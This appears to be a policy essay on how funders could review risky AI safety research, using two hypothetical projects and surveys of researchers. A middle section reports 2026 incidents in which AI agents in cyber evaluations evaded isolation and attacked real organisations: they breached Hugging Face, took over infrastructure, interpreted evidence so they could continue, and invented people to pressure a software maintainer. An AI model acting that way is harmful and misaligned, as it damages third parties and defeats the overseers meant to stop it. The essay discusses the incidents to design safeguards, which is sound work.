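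A funder's own panel avoids this difficulty, because the funder already has a relationship with every applicant.

### Asking about habits or about effects

*Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?* (WillPearson, 2025) proposes that funders ask applicants how they make decisions. Pearson observes that application forms cover the planned research, the budget and past achievements, but not how applicants choose what to work on, handle safety concerns, notice when they are drifting from their priorities or settle disagreements. Pearson says that clinical trials, nuclear plants and space missions all require records of such decisions, but has not worked in those fields and invites corrections.

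The gap is real but not universal, since the AI Safety Fund's 2024 calls did ask how applicants would manage security-sensitive findings.

Asking about habits works well for Project A, because the researcher can promise to consult a named adviser about unexpected findings without revealing anything dangerous. Project B's researcher could answer just as well and still leave the connection open, so his funder also needs to see the network plan.

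Pearson hopes that the documents will grow into a shared library of objections and precautions. A library of mistakes in isolating AI agents would help anyone planning something like Project B, but Project A's entry would have to leave out the useful part. Pearson also suggests using language models to generate objections and draft the paperwork in minutes. Project A's researcher should run the models only on her own computer.

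Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 X-Risk Sheet contains questions about effects instead, but it does not provide a second reader. At Stanford, panel members added new issues to about three-quarters of the statements, so a funder who relied on a sheet alone would probably miss many issues. The sheet's questions would be more useful for starting a conversation with someone who can challenge the answers.

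### What machine learning researchers thought of review

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to agree.

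The survey question described a norm of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing and did not cover whether anyone should be able to block a paper or withhold a grant. The survey is also seven years old, and academics were more likely than others to respond.

Nobody surveyed at Stanford disagreed more than slightly with letting the panel reject funding proposals. Researchers expressed more doubt in interviews. Eleven of the 16 interviewed accepted this power to some degree, but five of those 11 wanted the panel to work with applicants first and reject only those who refused to engage. Some engineers feared that the power to reject proposals would discourage research on important questions.

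Zhang and colleagues also asked which parts of a study researchers should share. Of the respondents, 84% said a high-level description of the methods must always be public, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. These priorities suit research that becomes dangerous only when someone has the finished system. Project A calls for the opposite priorities, because the high-level description is the dangerous part.

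### Deciding what counts as dangerous

In *HLAI 2018 Field Report*, a post about a conference on human-level AI, a LessWrong member wanted there to be somewhere researchers could take dangerous ideas. Another member, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked what would count as dangerous. Military and surveillance research might qualify. But the category could not include all work that helps general AI more than long-term safety, because that describes almost all AI research, much of which could do enormous good.

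The post's author replied that researchers could decide for themselves which of their ideas seemed dangerous enough to discuss. This approach avoids the need for a definition, but it would miss researchers who don't see the danger in their own work. When someone asked what would happen after a researcher got in touch, the author wasn't sure, but suggested that the researcher might publish without some details or keep the idea secret. The author thought the main benefit would be that researchers no longer had to work through the consequences alone.

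Stanford's panel works without a definition. It asks all applicants about risks and uses its members' level of concern to decide which projects need more discussion. A funder of alignment research could do the same. If it flagged a project by mistake, the applicant would only need to have a conversation.

The objection is much stronger when a funder wants to refuse a grant, because an applicant deserves to know what standard she failed to meet. Leopoldina's joint committee calls research "concerning" if misuse can follow from it directly and the potential damage is substantial. Project A meets the first condition, but perhaps not the second if the saving is as modest as Shi and colleagues' results suggest. Project B meets neither, because it involves an accident rather than misuse, so the standard would have to cover accidents as well.

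Hendrycks and Mazeika instead recommend safety topics that are hard to turn to other uses. In computer security, for example, they favour programs that detect threats over programs that break into systems automatically. They also say that research on improving political leaders' decisions would be less worthwhile if it could not be done without advancing capabilities.

A funder with a limited budget and several proposals can ask which is likely to improve safety most relative to the capability it adds. This comparison is still difficult, but it doesn't rule out nearly the whole field, as a test of whether each project is dangerous in absolute terms would. Funders rarely have to apply that absolute test.

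### Time and friends

Stanford's statement is short, and one researcher described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of ways their technology could be misused. Nobody interviewed wanted a shorter form, but nearly everyone said they would not have time for a much longer process. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* cites a study of American astronomers and psychologists in which the average federal proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55. An extra page adds little to that work, though it adds proportionally more to a private foundation's short form.

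An independent researcher with no other income could find a two-week delay harder than the writing. The funder can shorten the delay by starting the review while it negotiates the budget.

Reviewing only the proposals likely to be funded saves reviewers' limited time. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) announced seed grants for 29 of 272 teams, so the panel would avoid reading about nine in ten proposals. Bernstein and colleagues think an initial check by staff could halve the professors' remaining work.

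The European Union used a similar filter in its Horizon 2020 research programme. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, all applicants completed a checklist, but only proposals in line for funding went through ethics review. At the European Research Council, staff decided which of these proposals needed a full screening by at least two outside experts, and the most serious cases then received a deeper assessment.

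If a fund received 90 applications a month, one in 50 resembled Project A, and two readers each spent half a day on every such application, the reviews would take less than two working days a month in total. Projects like B would add to that, since tests of AI agents are common.

A quick review can also become a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. Stanford's form makes box-ticking harder by asking for commitments specific to the project, but applicants could still copy them from an earlier successful application.

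Reviewers' friendships with applicants may distort a review more than haste does. Stanford's professors review people they work with, and their first comments are anonymous to protect those relationships. Alignment research is also a small field where many people's roles overlap. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* disclosed that the chair of GovAI's advisory board also worked at DeepMind, and that most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI asks people with a moderate or strong conflict not to take part in the decision, and those with a strong conflict not to offer opinions either.

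The earlier model of funders' errors gives an idea of how much it could matter if reviewers are friends of the applicant. If two independent readers must both approve a project worth −1, they wrongly approve it 2.5% of the time. If both are the applicant's friends and overrate her work by 0.5, the rate rises to 9.5%. Replacing one friend with a stranger lowers it to about 5%.

Reviewers who don't know the researcher are easy to find for Project B, because many security engineers have never met an alignment researcher. Project A needs at least one specialist. Suppose 20 people could judge the method, but half work for companies that train models and the researcher has worked with four of the others. That leaves six, enough for one review but not for many. The second reader could come from another field, as at Stanford, and know more about handling hazardous information than about neural networks.

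### Projects A and B under review

A foundation could combine these ideas as follows. On the first form, it asks only how applicants would handle an unexpected hazard. After choosing the projects it wants to fund, it asks those applicants what harm their work could do, during the research or afterwards, and offers a private conversation to anyone who needs one. A grant officer reads the answers and picks two readers.

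| Who reads | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Grant officer | The method and one sentence saying that it could make training noticeably cheaper | The whole proposal |
| First reader | The mechanism, explained in person to an academic who studies network internals | The whole proposal, checked by a security engineer |
| Second reader | The mechanism, explained in person to someone used to handling hazardous information | The whole proposal, checked by a researcher who has tested AI agents |
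| Committee and any co-funder | The same as the grant officer, plus the readers' verdict and conditions | The whole proposal and the readers' comments |

Project A's researcher cannot complete Stanford's form as it stands. Writing down her commitment to remove the readings that identify unneeded training examples would reveal the mechanism she means to contain. In the version that everyone sees, she promises to withhold part of the method's output until the readers agree to its release, and she tells only the readers which part.

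The reviewers ask how much money the trick would save at different scales, what it adds to the method that Shi and colleagues published, and whether the tool can still catch deceptive models without the revealing readings. Suppose they conclude that the saving is small for large models and that the tool works almost as well without those readings, so they recommend the grant on condition that the applicant keeps her promise. The committee doesn't fully understand the danger, so it has to trust the reviewers' account of it.

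If the readers disagree, the foundation's leadership could decide, as at Stanford. It would have less information than either reader, so it might first ask them to make the strongest case for refusal they can without describing the mechanism. If the foundation refused, Project A's researcher could still look for money elsewhere, which is how Bernstein and colleagues answer the charge that their own review threatens academic freedom. The next funder could then consult the same two readers.

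For Project B, the security engineer finds a connection for downloading software in the network plan, and no step in the procedure closes it before the agents start. The second reader asks who will watch the agents overnight and how quickly that person can stop them. The researcher adds a step to close the connection and an automatic block on outside traffic, and he shortens the runs so that he can supervise all of them.

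The foundation then pays in two instalments. The first covers the equipment. The foundation releases the second after the engineer has watched a harmless program fail to reach the internet from inside the finished system.

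## Review while the research runs and before it is published

Project B could still have an accident after a funder approves its network plan, because the finished system may differ from the plan and the agents may do things that neither the researcher nor the reviewers expected. In 2026 this happened to three of the best-equipped testers of AI agents: the companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three were measuring how well AI models could attack computer systems, which developers need to know to design safeguards. To see the models' full ability, they had switched off some of the protections that normally block such attacks.

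### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an accident very similar to the one Project B's reviewers would be looking for. Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In three of the tests, models broke into the systems of real organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

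Anthropic looked for such accidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 past runs, and by the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

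Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, that went unnoticed for about seven months because the company's first search missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the accidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

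### Internet access that AISI had allowed

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes runs in which staff gave agents a simulated network to attack and deliberately let them use the internet, partly to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

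AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. Before publishing its account in August, AISI told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted.

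Some of the instructions were faulty and led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. So even if a reviewer had rightly approved the test plan for one model, the plan could have needed another review for the next.

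### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet, but the isolation had flaws nobody at the company knew about. In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation got past it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material to help them solve their tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

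OpenAI's technical report lists several occasions when staff could have intervened. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the research infrastructure. They took that part offline and made repairs. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

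Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

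### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. It has since resumed both. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it sets out practices for organisations that test those models with reduced safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
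- Under close human supervision, the tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the isolation. The tester also confirms that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state what is out of bounds as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the set-up that might be false.
- A monitor watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

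Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a likely serious breach must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have had to pause the run, since the alert was real.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, in the replay the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easy test, because the designers already knew what had happened. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring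 flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic's tests showed that monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

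In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more formal kind of review in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines include automatic pauses and tamper-proof records of what agents did, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

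By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI names two bodies as reviewing or overseeing these decisions: its own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

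Outsiders have mostly examined the accidents afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, and the decision not to stop the run. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's broader agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

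Some outside evaluators may soon work inside the companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step framework for slowing AI development. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says several AI executives support it. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step, embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision of 27 June at the time, but only if they had access to the alerts and enough standing to object.

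### Conditions for a small grant

Project B's researcher has no security team, but he could adopt cheaper versions of most of these measures. The funder could write them into the grant agreement.

| Condition | Possible wording for Project B |
|---|---|
| Isolation check | Before each batch of runs, a harmless program tries to reach the internet. If it succeeds, no agent starts. |
| Power to stop | Any attempt to leave the test network ends the run automatically. A named person outside the project decides when work resumes. |
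| Incident reports | The researcher tells anyone affected immediately, and the funder within a day, if an agent contacts an outside system. |
| Payment by milestone | The funder pays for the full set of runs once a security engineer has read the logs of a trial batch. |
| Fresh review | The researcher asks before changing the model, allowing internet access, removing safeguards or running many more agents, and before restarting after an incident. |

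The isolation check takes almost no effort and directly addresses the fault at Anthropic. The agreement should name the person who does it, since Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice the open connection. The check would have helped less at OpenAI, where the controls blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet before the agent found a way around them, so Project B also needs the automatic stop.

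Pausing for every alert can be worth the cost even when few alerts are real. Suppose a pause wastes $200 of computing time and only one alert in 100 is real. Pausing for all 100 costs $20,000, which is worthwhile if the real one would otherwise have caused more harm than that, as an intrusion into a company's systems easily could.

The researcher should not decide alone when to restart, because he wants his results and may be inclined to explain an alert away. Anthropic found that even its human reviewers, who had less at stake, had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

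Whether a researcher has to report an incident should depend on what the agent did, not on how serious the researcher thinks it was. The Business Times cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI later said the activity did not amount to a security incident. Under the wording in the table, Project B's researcher would have to report a similar takeover without first deciding whether it was a security incident. His first report could be short, since Anthropic's experience suggests that early explanations are often wrong. The logs matter more, and he should store them where the agents cannot alter them.

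A trial batch can reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. At AISI, agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. If Project B's agents did so at the same rate, and the runs were independent, a trial of ten runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 30 would have a 92% chance. The incidents Anthropic found in its first search involved six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a trial of ten runs would have about a 0.04% chance of including one. Runs may not be independent, though. Some of AISI's agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online.

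The funder should pay when each check is completed, whether or not it finds a problem. Paying only for checks that find nothing would give the researcher a reason to hide an incident. If he lives on the grant, the funder should also pay his salary separately from the cost of the runs, so that a pause doesn't threaten his income. Otherwise, he might put off reporting a problem until after the next payment.

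Monitoring costs money too. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, which would be $1,000 on a budget of $5,000. Project B could rely on its automatic block on outside traffic instead, because its agents have no legitimate reason to connect to anything beyond the test network.

Only the last condition matters much for Project A. It could bind the researcher to her promise to consult a named adviser about unexpected findings, and could also cover any change she makes to her method to pursue such a finding.

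A foundation has less power than an AI company to enforce such rules. Anthropic can presumably refuse to give an unreleased model to a tester who ignores its practices, but a foundation can only withhold the next payment.

### What to hold back from publication

When a project ends, the reviewers can examine its results instead of predicting them. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the decision about publishing into what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that few AI researchers already publish a system that others can run straight away every time, and that many leave out details needed to repeat the work. Project A's researcher could therefore withhold some of her code without breaking with normal practice, though her reason would be unusual.

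If she leaves out the revealing readings, as she promised her reviewers, most other scientists cannot check all of her work. A few vetted laboratories could still check it under the controlled access in Navaie's rules.

Project B's researcher can publish almost everything, including near misses that would help others who test agents. He should withhold the identity of any outsider whose system the agents reached, and he should keep the details of any security flaw private until it is fixed. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. It has since published the transcript it found most worrying, so that other researchers could build on its analysis.

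### Who decides, and for how long

OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour in September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag an incident and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide. OpenAI wants to publish reports even before it has fully solved the problems they describe. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company acknowledged the industry has no common standard for what developers should disclose. The oldest of the six cases OpenAI released that month dated from October 2025.

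An AI company that follows such a framework still decides whether to publish information that would embarrass it. A foundation whose grant led to an accident would have a similar reason to withhold information. An independent researcher usually has the opposite incentive, because her next grant may depend on what she publishes, so neither she nor the funder should decide alone whether to publish.

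The two readers who assessed Project A before the grant are good candidates to review the draft paper, because consulting them reveals the mechanism to nobody new. But because they already know the mechanism, they cannot easily judge whether others could work it out from the paper. Another specialist could try to guess it from the draft, as a vetted reader might have done with the warning in her application.

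The grant agreement should cover what happens if the readers are slow or disagree. One option is to give the readers 30 days, after which the researcher may publish whatever they have cleared. They should also give her their reasons in writing. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and think that established procedures for these decisions would make this harder. They also suggest that assessing risk at the start of a project could reduce the need for restrictions at the end. For example, if anyone had foreseen the revealing readings in Project A, the researcher might have designed a tool that never produced them.

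Restrictions lose their value as other people make the same discovery. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone else will publish Project A's trick. The chance that it is still secret is 70% after one year, 49% after two and 34% after three. After two years, the restriction is slightly more likely than not to be useless, yet it still prevents other scientists from checking the withheld part. This supports reviewing the restriction every year, and sooner if a vetted laboratory finds that the trick doesn't work.

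The agreement should also say who will carry out that review, because funds close and readers change jobs. If nobody has the authority to lift a one-year restriction, it could last indefinitely.
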